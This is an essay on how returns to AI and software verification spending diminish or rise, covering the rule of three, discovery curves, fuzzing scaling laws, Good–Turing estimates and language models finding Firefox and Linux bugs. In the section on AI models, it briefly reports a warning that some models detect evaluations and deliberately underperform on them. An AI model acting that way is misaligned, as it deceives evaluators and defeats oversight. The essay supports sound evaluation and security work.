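# Diminishing and increasing returns to spending on AI verification

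## What verification spending buys and how its returns are measured

Verification is any activity that produces evidence about whether a system behaves as required. AI companies pay for it before they release a model, and so do the outside evaluators and government institutes that check their work. Most of the money goes to four activities. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the system fail, for example by coaxing a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. Testing runs the system on a set of inputs and scores the results. A formal proof shows mathematically that a program meets its specification, the exact statement of how it must behave. An audit examines a system along with the records and procedures of the organisation behind it.

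Verification takes time, computing power and skilled labour, so whoever funds it has to ask how much assurance another hour or dollar will add. Engineers have asked the same about ordinary software since the 1960s. *The First 50 Years of Software Reliability Engineering* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who in 1968 called testing "a very inefficient way of convincing oneself" that a program is correct. Half a century later, engineers still relied largely on instinct to decide how much to test. In *Assurance in Software Testing*, Böhme (2018) describes meeting a company whose testing tool helps to certify medical devices. The certification scheme set no minimum amount of testing and no tolerable level of remaining risk. Individual researchers decided when to stop testing, mostly from experience.

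### Faults, risk and confidence

The easiest result of verification to count is the number of faults found, such as bugs in a program or prompts that make a model misbehave. Repairing these faults lowers the residual risk, which is the chance or expected cost of the failures that remain after repairs. Verification spending also buys assurance, which is justified confidence that a system meets a stated requirement. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) defines assurance in terms of "grounds for sufficient confidence", so a developer who ships a perfectly safe model without checking it has no assurance. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends stating that confidence as a probability, partly because a number helps developers decide when they have done enough.

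The number of faults found can be a poor measure of the other two. The classic example is Adams's study of nine large IBM software products, which Zhao (2026) revisits in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. About a third of the faults in the study belonged to a class that caused a failure, on average, once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Zhao calculates that removing a hundred such faults lowers the failure rate by 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years lowers it by 0.2, ten times as much.

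Confidence can also change while the risk stays the same. If a tester runs 3,000 representative inputs and none fails, the system is as risky as before, but everyone now has good reason to think its failure rate is low. Confidence can even fall as the system gets safer. When a red team finds a serious fault in an unexpected place and the developer repairs it, the risk goes down, but people rightly become less confident in the parts nobody has examined.

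Zhao therefore separates debug testing, which looks for hard and suspicious cases so that developers can fix failures, from acceptance testing, which draws inputs as real users would supply them and asks whether the results support a claim about remaining risk. Debug testing is like driving lessons, where the instructor keeps returning to the manoeuvres that go wrong, while acceptance testing is like the driving test. Most red-teaming resembles debug testing, so the number of failures it finds does not translate directly into a failure rate. A tester who oversamples hard cases can still estimate the failure rate in ordinary use by weighting each result by how often such cases occur there, but only if those frequencies are known.

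### The discovery curve

A simple probability model shows how faults found and residual risk each respond to effort. Suppose a random test triggers fault i with probability pᵢ. The chance that n independent tests all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the expected number of distinct faults found after n tests is

S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ],

where the sum runs over all the faults in the system. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, apply this formula to fuzzing, the practice of running a program on very many automatically generated inputs to make it crash. They took the model from *STADS* (2018), which treats the tester as an ecologist who samples animals in a forest and keeps a list of the species. A plot of S(n) against n is the discovery curve.

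The marginal return, the extra yield from one more test, is the difference between neighbouring points on that curve:

S(n + 1) − S(n) = Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ.

Each term is the chance that fault i has escaped n tests, multiplied by the chance that the next test catches it. Every term shrinks as n grows, so returns diminish for any set of faults as long as the testing method stays the same.

The slope of the discovery curve, Σ pᵢ (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, is also the residual risk, meaning the expected failure rate per input that remains after n tests, provided that developers fix every fault they find, the test inputs resemble real use, and no input triggers two faults at once.

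Take a system with thirty faults: ten that a random input triggers with probability 1/100, ten at 1/10,000 and ten at 1/1,000,000.

| Tests run | Faults found, of 30 | Tests per new fault since the previous row | Failure rate left, per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 11 | 90 | 9×10⁻⁴ |
| 10,000 | 16 | 1,600 | 4×10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 21 | 20,000 | 9×10⁻⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 26 | 170,000 | 4×10⁻⁶ |

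The number of faults found rises steadily, by about five for every tenfold increase in testing, but the failure rate falls unevenly. It drops by a factor of about 100 over the first 1,000 tests, then by just over two, then by about 40, then again by just over two. The large drops come when testing eliminates the last of a whole class of faults. Between those drops, the tester keeps finding new faults at the usual pace, but the failure rate only roughly halves.

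The first 1,000 tests remove 99% of the original risk but leave nineteen of the thirty faults. The other 999,000 tests find fifteen more faults and remove less than 1% of the original risk. Whether those extra tests are worth buying depends on how much the system is used and the cost of a failure. Over a billion inputs, the system would fail about 900,000 times if testing stopped after 1,000 tests, and about 4,000 times if it continued to a million.

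Spreading the faults evenly over powers of ten is an assumption, though it has some support. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) builds on the same pattern of a few frequent faults and many rare ones, and cites a NASA study that documented it. Böhme and Falk use a similar spread to explain their finding that each new bug requires exponentially more machine time to find.

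A real tester does not know the pᵢ but can estimate the slope from the test results. Böhme recommends the Good–Turing estimate, f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of faults seen exactly once and n is the number of tests. In the example, a tester who logs every failure and leaves repairs until the end can expect about four such faults after 10,000 tests, which gives an estimate of about 4×10⁻⁴, the figure in the table.

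The computer scientist John Rushby objected to this kind of extrapolation from tests in 1992. He argued that a bridge behaves continuously, so an engineer can use a few measurements to infer how it handles the loads in between, whereas software can do something entirely different on the next input. Böhme answers that the estimate doesn't need continuity, because it uses only how often sampling still turns up something new. Böhme concedes that one can write a program with a branch that random inputs practically never reach, but says typical programs do not look like that. This is a fair answer for accidental faults, but it does not help against a trigger that somebody has hidden on purpose.

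Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that the supply of undiscovered security flaws is effectively unlimited. The argument draws on results in the theory of computing, including Rice's theorem, under which no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. If Spring is right, repairing many flaws is no evidence that few remain, and organisations should favour fast patching and systems that withstand a breach. An unlimited supply of faults need not mean a high failure rate, however. In the geometric model there are infinitely many faults, but their rates add up to a finite sum. Spring's conclusion applies most strongly when someone is deliberately searching for faults. An ordinary user meets a one-in-a-million fault about once in a million inputs, but an attacker who has found it can use it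 every time. Security against attackers therefore depends on how much effort it takes to find the easiest remaining fault.

### What a run without failures shows

A test often finds no failures, and the number of trials then gives an upper bound on the failure rate. If each of n independent trials fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. By this "rule of three", n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, gave the rule for n above 30 and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

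*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AI models. A model that refuses all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set, has a 95% upper bound of 0.57% on its harm rate, or about one in 174. A clean run of 2,100 prompts lowers the bound to 0.14%. Such results are useful for common harms but weak evidence about rare ones, since a model that misbehaves once in a thousand prompts has a 59% chance of passing all 520. A bound ten times lower needs ten times as many clean trials, and for fatal car crashes the same arithmetic requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

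Confidence in a system therefore tends to lag behind reductions in its risk. In the worked example, the failure rate after 100,000 tests is about 9 in a million, but the tester doesn't know that. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes 300,000 further trials without a failure, and the system has only about a 7% chance of getting through them. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which the system would pass about three times in four. A system's failure rate has to be well below a given limit before testers can cheaply show that it is under that limit.

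Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, used real work to measure the delay between a risk falling below a threshold and a tester being able to certify that it has. They took 4,961 recorded sessions in which AI agents wrote code for users, used a language model to identify the failures, and then drew sessions at random as a tester would. The risk they tracked was the chance that the next session shows a type of failure not seen before. Because they had the whole collection, they could compute the true value at every step. It started around 0.15 and slowly fell below 0.1. Certifying with 95% confidence that it was below 0.1 took 3,045 sessions on average. They also proved that no method with such a guarantee can limit the delay when the true value is only just under the threshold. Once the value is some fixed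 distance below, their own method stops soon afterwards. A safety margin therefore means both fewer failures and less testing before certification.

The cost of the certificate also depends on whether reliable labels or sessions are scarce. When Li and colleagues added a cheap automatic judge that was right about 82% of the time, they needed 896 reliable labels instead of 3,045, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

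Several conditions stand behind the figure of 3/n, and Kaur finds that AI evaluations often strain them:

- **Independence.** Test writers tend to produce prompts in families of near-paraphrases. With 25 prompts to a family and a modest correlation of 0.1 within each, 520 prompts carry roughly the information of 150.
- **What counts as a trial.** An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each one building on the last reply, has run one trial and not a hundred.
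- **Resemblance to use.** A clean run bounds the failure rate on inputs like those in the test. Without some further argument that people will use the model in the same way, it places no bound on failures after release.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that combining several such bounds, say one for each category of harm, also makes the total more pessimistic than the nominal 5%. No amount of sampling can bound the expected damage if an event too rare to show up in tests could do unlimited harm, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that their own method has this limitation.

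### Falling returns, rising returns and jumps

Returns diminish when each further unit of effort yields less than the one before. Saturation is the point at which more of the same effort yields almost nothing new, whether or not faults remain. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports no failures in 100,000 runs for some pairings of a model with a question template, but the researchers still thought that failures might emerge with a larger budget. The rule of three supports this, since 100,000 runs without a failure only bound the failure rate at 3 in 100,000, while "five nines", or 99.999% reliability, allows at most 1 in 100,000.

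A step change is a jump in how much a given budget allows verifiers to find or prove, caused by a new technique rather than more effort. In the formula, more effort raises n, while a new technique changes the pᵢ and so replaces the whole curve. For example, some file formats begin with a fixed sequence of bytes, and a program rejects any file that lacks it. If the sequence is four bytes long, a random input has about one chance in four billion of getting past this check. A fuzzer that works at random will saturate early, without finding any of the faults behind the check. Changing the fuzzer to write the four bytes itself gets every input past the check.

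Techniques can produce the same kind of jump in assurance. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model nine times in ten and an acceptable model one time in ten. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe drop by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts that draws a harmful reply from the unsafe model once in a thousand tries, and from the acceptable one half as often, would need about 4,400 clean results to lower the odds by the same factor. The numbers are illustrative, but the logic holds generally. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence when it fails, even if its success rate is high. To tell which kind of campaign they have, evaluators must try it on a model they already know to be unsafe, and Kaur reports that almost no laboratory publishes that result.

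Returns increase when each further unit of effort yields more than the one before. Under the formula, random testing with a fixed method cannot do this, so increasing returns must have other causes. One is a fixed cost, since a team may spend months building a realistic test environment or writing a precise specification before it gets any results, which then come quickly. Tools that also work on the next system spread that cost over more results. Learning has a similar effect, because a red-teamer who has worked out why one trick succeeds will find the next one faster, which amounts to raising the pᵢ as testing continues.

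Returns can also increase because some guarantees are all-or-nothing. Half a proof may expose some bugs, but it does not establish the theorem. Statistical thresholds work similarly. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at the 95% confidence level takes 299 trials without harm, so a regulator who insists on that standard gets no certificate until all 299 are complete.

### How AI models differ from ordinary software

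Much of the evidence on returns comes from ordinary software, where bugs are comparatively easy to count and machines can run billions of tests. If a deterministic program fails on an input, it will fail again whenever it gets that input in the same state. A language model's output is partly random, so a prompt that passes today may fail tomorrow. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) drew 100 responses for each combination of prompt and settings and found intermittent failures in every model it covered. Samples of one to three responses would have understated the risk. The difference from software is partly one of degree. Böhme cites engineers with experience at Facebook who advise treating all tests as "flaky", meaning that they may give different results on different runs.

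Statistical failures matter because of the scale of use. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) approximates expected failures as the number of queries multiplied by the failure probability. Almost any test set would miss a failure that occurs once in a million queries, but a billion queries would produce about a thousand of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from small tests. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad behaviour, then project how the largest of these probabilities will grow with up to a thousand times more queries.

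Inputs and failures are also harder to define for AI models than for ordinary software. Anything a person can type is an input to a chatbot, so testers cannot cover all inputs evenly. Li and colleagues note that testers instead aim to cover the way people will use the system. Deciding whether an answer is harmful takes more judgement than recognising a crash. The number of distinct failures also depends on how they are grouped. Li and colleagues got 538 types of failure with one method and 451 with another. The vertical axis of a discovery curve for an AI model therefore depends partly on the researcher's choices. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem. As Böhme observes, test statistics cover only the failures that a tool can recognise, and a proof holds only relative to its specification. But ordinary programs seldom adjust their behaviour to a test, whereas Kaur warns that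 some AI models can detect an evaluation and deliberately underperform on it. A clean result from such a model gives less assurance than the formulas suggest.

New model versions also add to verification costs. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI that acts in the physical world, recommends that every assurance claim name the model version and state which changes require new validation. Programmers can usually identify the lines they changed when patching ordinary software, but retraining can change a model's behaviour anywhere. As a result, 3,000 trials without a failure on one version give no firm bound on the next version's failure rate, and the developer has to pay for much of the testing again. Frequent releases make test results outdated sooner, which favours spending on tools that testers can reuse, such as the test environment, prompts and grading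 software.

The discovery formula requires only that some faults be more likely to appear than others, so the general pattern, in which faults are easy to find at first and harder to find later, should hold for AI models as well. Specific figures from software, such as how much more machine time the next bug will take, apply less well to AI models, and raw fault counts hardly apply at all. Repairs are also less dependable, because a model has no faulty line of code for a developer to correct.

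## Fuzzing and the rising cost of each new bug

Some of the best measurements of falling returns come from fuzzing, which is also a large expense. Böhme and Falk report that Google had run fuzzers continuously on more than 25,000 machines since December 2016, and that by 2020 the fuzzers had found about 16,000 bugs in the Chrome browser and 11,000 in over 160 open-source projects.

### How a fuzzer works

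In a talk for the software-research event It Will Never Work in Theory, Böhme explained the main kinds of fuzzer with a toy program that reads four characters and crashes only on the input "bad!". The program checks the characters one at a time, so it has five paths, four that end at a failed check and one that ends in the crash.

A whitebox fuzzer analyses the code, finds an input that leads down each path and tries them in turn. It needs about three inputs on average to find the crash, and on a program without a bug it could in principle prove that there is none. A blackbox fuzzer does not analyse the code and picks characters at random. Each character has 256 possible values, so it needs about 256⁴, or four billion, inputs, but Böhme's machine generates that many in 6.3 seconds. On real programs, whitebox analysis can take so long per input that random guessing finds more bugs in the same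 time.

Fuzzers can also start from an existing input, called a seed. If the tester supplies "bad?" and the fuzzer replaces one random character with a random value, it produces "bad!" with probability 1/4 × 1/256, or about once in 1,000 tries. A greybox fuzzer gets much of this benefit without a seed so close to the target. It records which parts of the program each input reaches, and keeps any input that reaches new code as a seed for further changes. From a random start, it takes about 1,024 inputs to get the "b" into place. Each success adds a seed, but only the newest is useful for the next step, so the "a" takes about 2,048 inputs, the "d" 3,072 and the "!" 4,096. The total is roughly 10,000 inputs instead of four billion.

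### What more machines buy

Böhme and Falk studied how much more a greybox fuzzer finds when the tester adds machines. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs. They ran LibFuzzer for six hours at a time on 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source software, and on 25 programs that each had a known vulnerability, from a Google test suite. They ran AFL on six more programs, including libxml2, a library that reads XML files, which they fuzzed for 90 days at a time. The study used about four CPU-years, about two and a half of them on libxml2.

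Böhme and Falk simulated the machine counts. They recorded when each discovery happened, then divided the times by 2, 4, 8 and so on, as if a faster fuzzer had produced the same inputs sooner. "Sixty-four machines for 45 minutes" therefore means one machine for 48 hours. This method assumes that machines share every useful seed instantly and without overhead, which makes large fleets look more effective than they would be. In a preliminary test, 32 greybox fuzzers that did not share seeds scaled little better than 32 blackbox ones.

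They summarise the results in two main laws. The first is that finding linearly more bugs in the same time takes exponentially more machines, so each doubling of machines adds about the same number of bugs. The second is that finding the same bugs faster takes only linearly more machines. With 512 machines instead of one, the time to make 166 fuzzing campaigns crash drops from almost six hours to under a minute. The second law follows from the method, which models 512 machines by dividing every time by 512. Only the first law is a finding, and strictly it describes longer running times rather than more machines.

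Böhme and Falk tested the first law by plotting discoveries against the logarithm of the number of machines and fitting a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in discoveries that the line explains.

| What they counted | Fuzzer | Programs | Machines | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigns that crashed | LibFuzzer | 263 | 1–8 | 98.8% |
| Code features reached | LibFuzzer | 263 | 1–8 | 99.9% |
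| Code branches reached | LibFuzzer | 263 | 1–8 | 99.6% |
| Known vulnerabilities, in 1 minute | LibFuzzer | 25 | 1–256 | 98.6% |
| Known vulnerabilities, in 8 minutes | LibFuzzer | 25 | 1–32 | 97.3% |
| Seeds added | AFL | 6, separately | 1–64 | 81–99.9% |
| Share of AFL's coverage map filled | AFL | 6, separately | 1–64 | 73–98% |

The AFL results fit the law less closely. For three of the six programs, each doubling tended to add fewer seeds than the one before, which is worse than it predicts. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines filled no more of the coverage map than eight. On libxml2, coverage suddenly picked up late in the campaign. Böhme and Falk extended those runs to three months and found two separate straight stretches, each with an R² above 99%.

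High R² values are weaker evidence for a logarithm than they look, because a curve that grew as the fifth root of effort would also score above 99% over an eightfold range and about 98% over a 256-fold range. The fits show that returns fall steeply, but they don't establish which formula to use for a forecast far beyond the data. The bug counts are also limited because LibFuzzer stops at the first crash. Each program therefore contributes at most one bug, and the study never measured the effort needed to find a second or tenth bug in the same program. For these later bugs, the law relies on the coverage results and a probability model.

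### Why each doubling finds about as many bugs as the last

In the discovery formula, if a random input triggers a bug with probability p, n tests will find that bug with probability of about 1 − e^(−pn). This probability is close to zero while n is far below 1/p, reaches 63% at n = 1/p, and passes 99% at n = 5/p. So after n tests, the tester has found most of the bugs with p above 1/n and few of those below.

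Now suppose that the logarithms of the pᵢ lie evenly along a line. There are then equally many bugs, say b, in every factor of two: b bugs with p between 1/1,000 and 1/2,000, another b between 1/2,000 and 1/4,000, and so on. Doubling n moves the threshold from 1/n to 1/(2n) and exposes the next b bugs. The calculation can also be done exactly. An even spread means that the density of bugs at p is c/p, where c = b/ln 2, so

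S(2n) − S(n) = ∫ (e^(−pn) − e^(−2pn)) (c/p) dp = c ln 2 = b.

As long as bugs remain on both sides of the threshold, each doubling of the number of tests, n, uncovers the same number of new bugs, b, so the discovery curve rises as b log₂ n. Its slope, the chance that the next test finds something new, is c/n, where c = b/ln 2.

Böhme and Falk simulated this spread with probabilities down to about one in four billion. The chance of finding a single bug rose in an S-shape, and the S-shapes for a thousand bugs added up to an almost straight line. The law fails if all bugs are equally likely to appear, or if the probabilities are evenly spread instead of their logarithms. Böhme and Falk infer from the straight lines in their measurements that real bugs roughly follow the pattern the law requires, so those lines are not independent evidence for the pattern.

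The law has consequences for a contest between a defender and an attacker, but the paper's opening example understates the attacker's chances. In the example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it switches to 2.5 million for a month and finds five new critical bugs. Böhme and Falk suggest that an attacker with 5 million machines would then have a chance of about 15% or less of finding another. But a hundredfold increase is 6.6 doublings, so five bugs means 0.75 expected bugs per doubling. If bugs turn up independently, the chance of finding at least one in the next doubling is about 53%. The 15% figure would be right if the hundredfold increase had found only one bug.

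Even 53% is too low for an attacker who starts afresh with random inputs, because the attacker's 5 million machine-months add to Google's 2.5 million and triple the total. The expected number of new bugs is then 1.2. An attacker who matches Google's 2.5 million can expect 0.75. One with a tenth of that has about a 10% chance of finding a new bug, so outspending an attacker lowers the danger only in proportion to the money spent.

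### Earlier evidence from failure records

Software engineers had found the same curve decades earlier in their studies of failures. A software reliability growth model fits a curve to the failures a team has seen while testing and repairing a program, then extends it to predict later failures. *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) explains why the failure rate of a large system falls only as k/t, where k is a constant, even though the chance that any single bug survives t tests falls exponentially. It shows that many exponentials with different rates can add up to k/t, which is the slope c/n derived above. The mean time to failure is then t/k, so making a program twice as reliable takes twice the total testing. The paper cites a widely accepted rule that software needs at least 10,000 hours of testing to reach a mean time to failure of 10,000 hours.

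Part of this result holds for any spread of bugs. After n tests, a bug that each test has probability p of triggering contributes about p·e^(−pn) to the expected failure rate. This contribution is largest, at about 0.37/n, when p = 1/n. A program that started with B bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most about 0.37B/n. The failure rate stays close to a k/t curve only if the program has bugs of every degree of rarity.

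Adams's 1984 study of nine IBM products, mentioned earlier for its many faults that appear once in 5,000 years, shows how rarity is distributed in practice. Cobb and Mills (1990), in *Engineering Software Under Statistical Quality-Control*, reproduce the averages:

| Average time between appearances | Share of faults fixed | Share of failures users see |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 years | 33.4% | 0.8% |
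| 1,580 years | 28.2% | 2.1% |
| 500 years | 18.7% | 4.4% |
| 158 years | 10.6% | 7.9% |
| 50 years | 5.2% | 12.3% |
| 15.8 years | 2.5% | 18.7% |
| 5 years | 1.0% | 23.7% |
| 1.58 years | 0.4% | 30.0% |

Each row covers faults about three times as common as those in the row above, so an even logarithmic spread would put the same share of faults in every row. The two rarest classes come close to this. Among the more common faults, each class contains roughly one and a half to two and a half times as many faults as the next more common class. At first, each doubling of these products' use would have exposed more faults than the previous doubling, and only later about the same number. Brady and colleagues also found that the table approaches an even spread among the rarest faults. Some of this levelling-off may be due to faults so rare that no customer had encountered them yet.

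The nine products had almost identical distributions, with between 31% and 34% of faults in the rarest class. Cobb and Mills used the averages to compare two ways of testing. Fixing the two most common classes takes 1.4% of the repairs and removes 53.7% of the failures, while fixing the two rarest takes 61.6% of the repairs and removes 2.9%. They calculated that tests drawn from ordinary use raise the mean time to failure 21 times as much per repair as tests equally likely to hit any fault. Cobb and Mills were promoting a development method built around tests drawn from ordinary use, and their figure applies to accidental failures, not to attackers who look for rare faults. They also report Adams's finding that most failures came from an earlier attempt to fix something else, so repairing a fault that appears once in 5,000 years could easily do more harm than good.

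Reliability growth models can also suggest trends that the data do not support. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted a standard model to 14 days of failures from an IBM product. The fitted curve steepens throughout those 14 days, meaning that failures arrive faster and faster. Extended to 21 days, the curve starts to flatten at about day 14.6. This bend lies outside the data and comes from the formula, but a manager might read it as a forecast that testing will soon find fewer failures per day. Huynh also used 200 simulated histories, whose true shape was known, to test a statistical procedure for counting such bends. The procedure gave a single definite answer in 22 cases, and 11 of those answers were wrong.

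### Estimating what the next test will find

A tester can estimate the curve's current slope without choosing a formula for the whole curve. The Good–Turing estimate of the slope is the number of things seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War, according to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*.

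Suppose a fuzzer has run 1,000 inputs and the tester groups them by the path they took through the program. Three common paths account for 992 inputs, a fourth path for four, and four other paths appeared once each. The estimated chance that the next input takes a new path is the number of paths seen once divided by the number of inputs, or 4/1,000, so the tester can expect to wait about 250 inputs for one. The estimate works because a path with probability p appears exactly once in n tests with probability np(1 − p)^(n−1). Adding this up over all paths gives the expected number of paths seen once, and dividing by n gives Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1), which is exactly the chance that the nth test finds a new path.

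*STADS* applies the estimate to a week of fuzzing libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had reached 447 paths exactly once, so the next input had about 7 chances in a million of taking a new path. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, there were 95 such paths, and the chance was 0.8 in a million. The chance had fallen by a factor of nine, whereas on a logarithmic curve doubling the effort would have halved it. The steeper fall was a sign that the fuzzer was running out of paths. Such estimates can save money. When Böhme wrote *STADS*, OSS-Fuzz gave every project roughly the same machine time, although some campaigns stalled within hours and others kept making progress for days.

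Estimating the total number of paths is harder than estimating the slope. The formula in *STADS* estimates the number of unseen paths as f₁²/(2f₂), where f₂ is the number of paths seen exactly twice. After one day this gave 95²/(2 × 42), or about 107, and the fuzzer's display would have shown 98% of paths covered. The fuzzer found roughly 300 more paths over the next six days, but it never found a crash.

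All these estimates apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate, so they can mislead. A fuzzer stuck at the four-byte check described earlier keeps running the same few paths, and soon each has turned up more than once. The estimate then drops to zero, even though the code behind the check hasn't been tested. The estimate is about right for random inputs, but an attacker who knows the file format will write the four bytes correctly.

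Greybox fuzzers add a further problem because their chance of finding a bug changes as they save new seeds. In Böhme's toy program, a fuzzer that starts from four random letters and changes one character at a time has no chance of causing the crash on its next input. Once it has saved "bad?" as a seed, the chance is about one in 4,000. Nothing in the early results shows that the risk of a crash will rise. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* concludes that testers cannot estimate this risk directly and should use the chance of reaching new code as an upper bound.

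That bound can be very loose. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program with a rarely visited region whose paths run through about 1,000 blocks of code. When the 100th test is the first to enter the region, the number of blocks seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. The Good–Turing estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.2, although a probability cannot exceed 1. They propose counting the tests that reach such blocks instead of the blocks themselves, which gives 3 out of 100, or 0.03. In trials on eight real programs, testers who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a threshold would have wasted about seven times as much time as testers who used the new estimate. Good–Turing therefore tends to overstate the risk in code the fuzzer can reach, and it does not measure the risk in the rest of the code.

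### When to stop

Once a tester can estimate the cost of the next bug, the remaining question is whether that bug is worth finding. Microsoft Research's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* (2014), a blog post in which a Microsoft data scientist gives a personal view, answers it with a cost equation. Let X be the cost of running one input, Y the cost of handling a bug found in-house, and C the cost of setting up. Let T be the cost of responding to a vulnerability after release, and q the chance that outsiders find or exploit a bug that is still there. If the program has B bugs and N inputs have found U(N) of them, the total cost is

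C + XN + Y·U(N) + qT·(B − U(N)).

If the next bug takes ΔN more inputs, finding and handling it costs X·ΔN + Y. Fuzzing is worth continuing as long as that is less than qT, the cost of a vulnerability multiplied by the chance that it comes to light.

Combining this rule with the logarithmic curve gives a budget. Suppose that responding to a vulnerability costs $500,000, outsiders find one remaining bug in five, and handling a bug in-house costs $10,000. Finding a bug is then worth $90,000. If each doubling of effort finds one bug, then after N inputs the next bug takes about N/1.44 more, so the tester should stop when the total machine bill reaches 1.44 times $90,000, or about $130,000. If each bug were worth ten times as much, the tester should spend ten times as much, but the extra $1.2 million would find only 3.3 more bugs.

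The post simplifies the rule by assuming that q is constant. Bugs that a defender needs billions of inputs to find are probably also harder for outsiders to find, which would be a reason to stop earlier. But Microsoft Research notes that state-backed groups don't need to make a profit and will fuzz past any stopping point that a company chooses on commercial grounds. From a pure security standpoint, the post recommends fuzzing "indefinitely".

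A flat curve is also poor evidence that the next bug will be expensive to find. The post describes a program with two equally large groups of bugs, one much harder to trigger than the other. The curve levels off once the fuzzer has found the first group, and extrapolation can't reveal the second until the fuzzer starts hitting it. Coverage follows a similar pattern across the two stretches in the libxml2 data.

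For this reason the post recommends spending on different fuzzers before spending on longer runs. As evidence, it cites the common experience of running a sophisticated fuzzer for many millions of inputs and then seeing someone find plenty of new bugs the next day with five lines of Python. The chance of hitting a bug seems to depend more on the fuzzer than on the program. Extending one fuzzer's run from a month to a year doubles its length 3.6 times, and the post predicts that running twelve different fuzzers for a month would find more good bugs. Brady and colleagues reported the same pattern with human testers. When a debugging team had reached diminishing returns and passed the software on, the next tester often found important bugs quickly.

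Better fuzzers can lower the cost of the next bug by much more than extra machines can. The greybox method, for example, cut the number of inputs needed from four billion to 10,000. Hamelin, in *Preprint survey*, a commentary on Böhme and Falk's paper, expects such gains to be temporary. A smarter fuzzer finds a new batch of bugs at low cost, but once it has found nearly all of them, the cost of the next one rises exponentially again.

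## Language models searching code that had already been tested

Throughout 2025 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in code that had already been fuzzed for years. In April 2026 it fixed 423. Most of the increase came from language models, which can read source code, guess where it goes wrong and write a test to check the guess. Language models have since found unexpected bugs in other well-tested software too. Comparing the bugs found by the old and new searches gives a rough estimate of how many both have missed.

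### Firefox

Mozilla had tried language models on its riskiest code before, starting with models such as GPT-4, but these earlier attempts raised too many false alarms. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the improvement to more capable models and to better harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Mozilla uses its harness to point the model at one part of the code, tell it that there is a bug there and ask for a test case that triggers it. The model can run the test itself and discard any suspected bug that it can't reproduce.

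Anthropic ran the first large search in early 2026, using Claude Opus 4.6 to go through nearly 6,000 files in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*). Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity Firefox vulnerabilities it fixed in 2025.

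Mozilla then searched with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger model. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026), the Firefox 150 release in April fixed 271 vulnerabilities that this model had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. The bugs Mozilla later made public included a 15-year-old bug, a 20-year-old bug, and one in code that researchers inside and outside Mozilla had fuzzed extensively.

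The jump from 22 to 271 was not due to the better model alone. Between the two searches, Mozilla built a pipeline that ran many jobs in parallel, removed duplicates and passed the results to engineers. Neither company reports how much machine time its search used, so part of the jump may come from using more of it. The pipeline is also a fixed cost that raises later returns. Building it took a lot of trial and error, but Mozilla says that swapping in a new model was trivial afterward.

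Results from the Linux kernel suggest that models and tooling both matter. WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* describes work by Yan Shoshitaishvili and undergraduates at Arizona State University, who found about 300 flaws with older GPT models, while Mythos had reportedly found 479. They attributed the gap to workflow. Giving three GPT models a similar workflow raised the total to about 600, and training them on the properties of known vulnerabilities raised it to about 1,000. OpenAI instead kept the tooling the same and changed the model. InternetUA's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber showed that 948 Linux vulnerabilities were exploitable, against 166 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That test measured skill at exploiting flaws rather than finding them, but it shows how much a new model can change results on its own.

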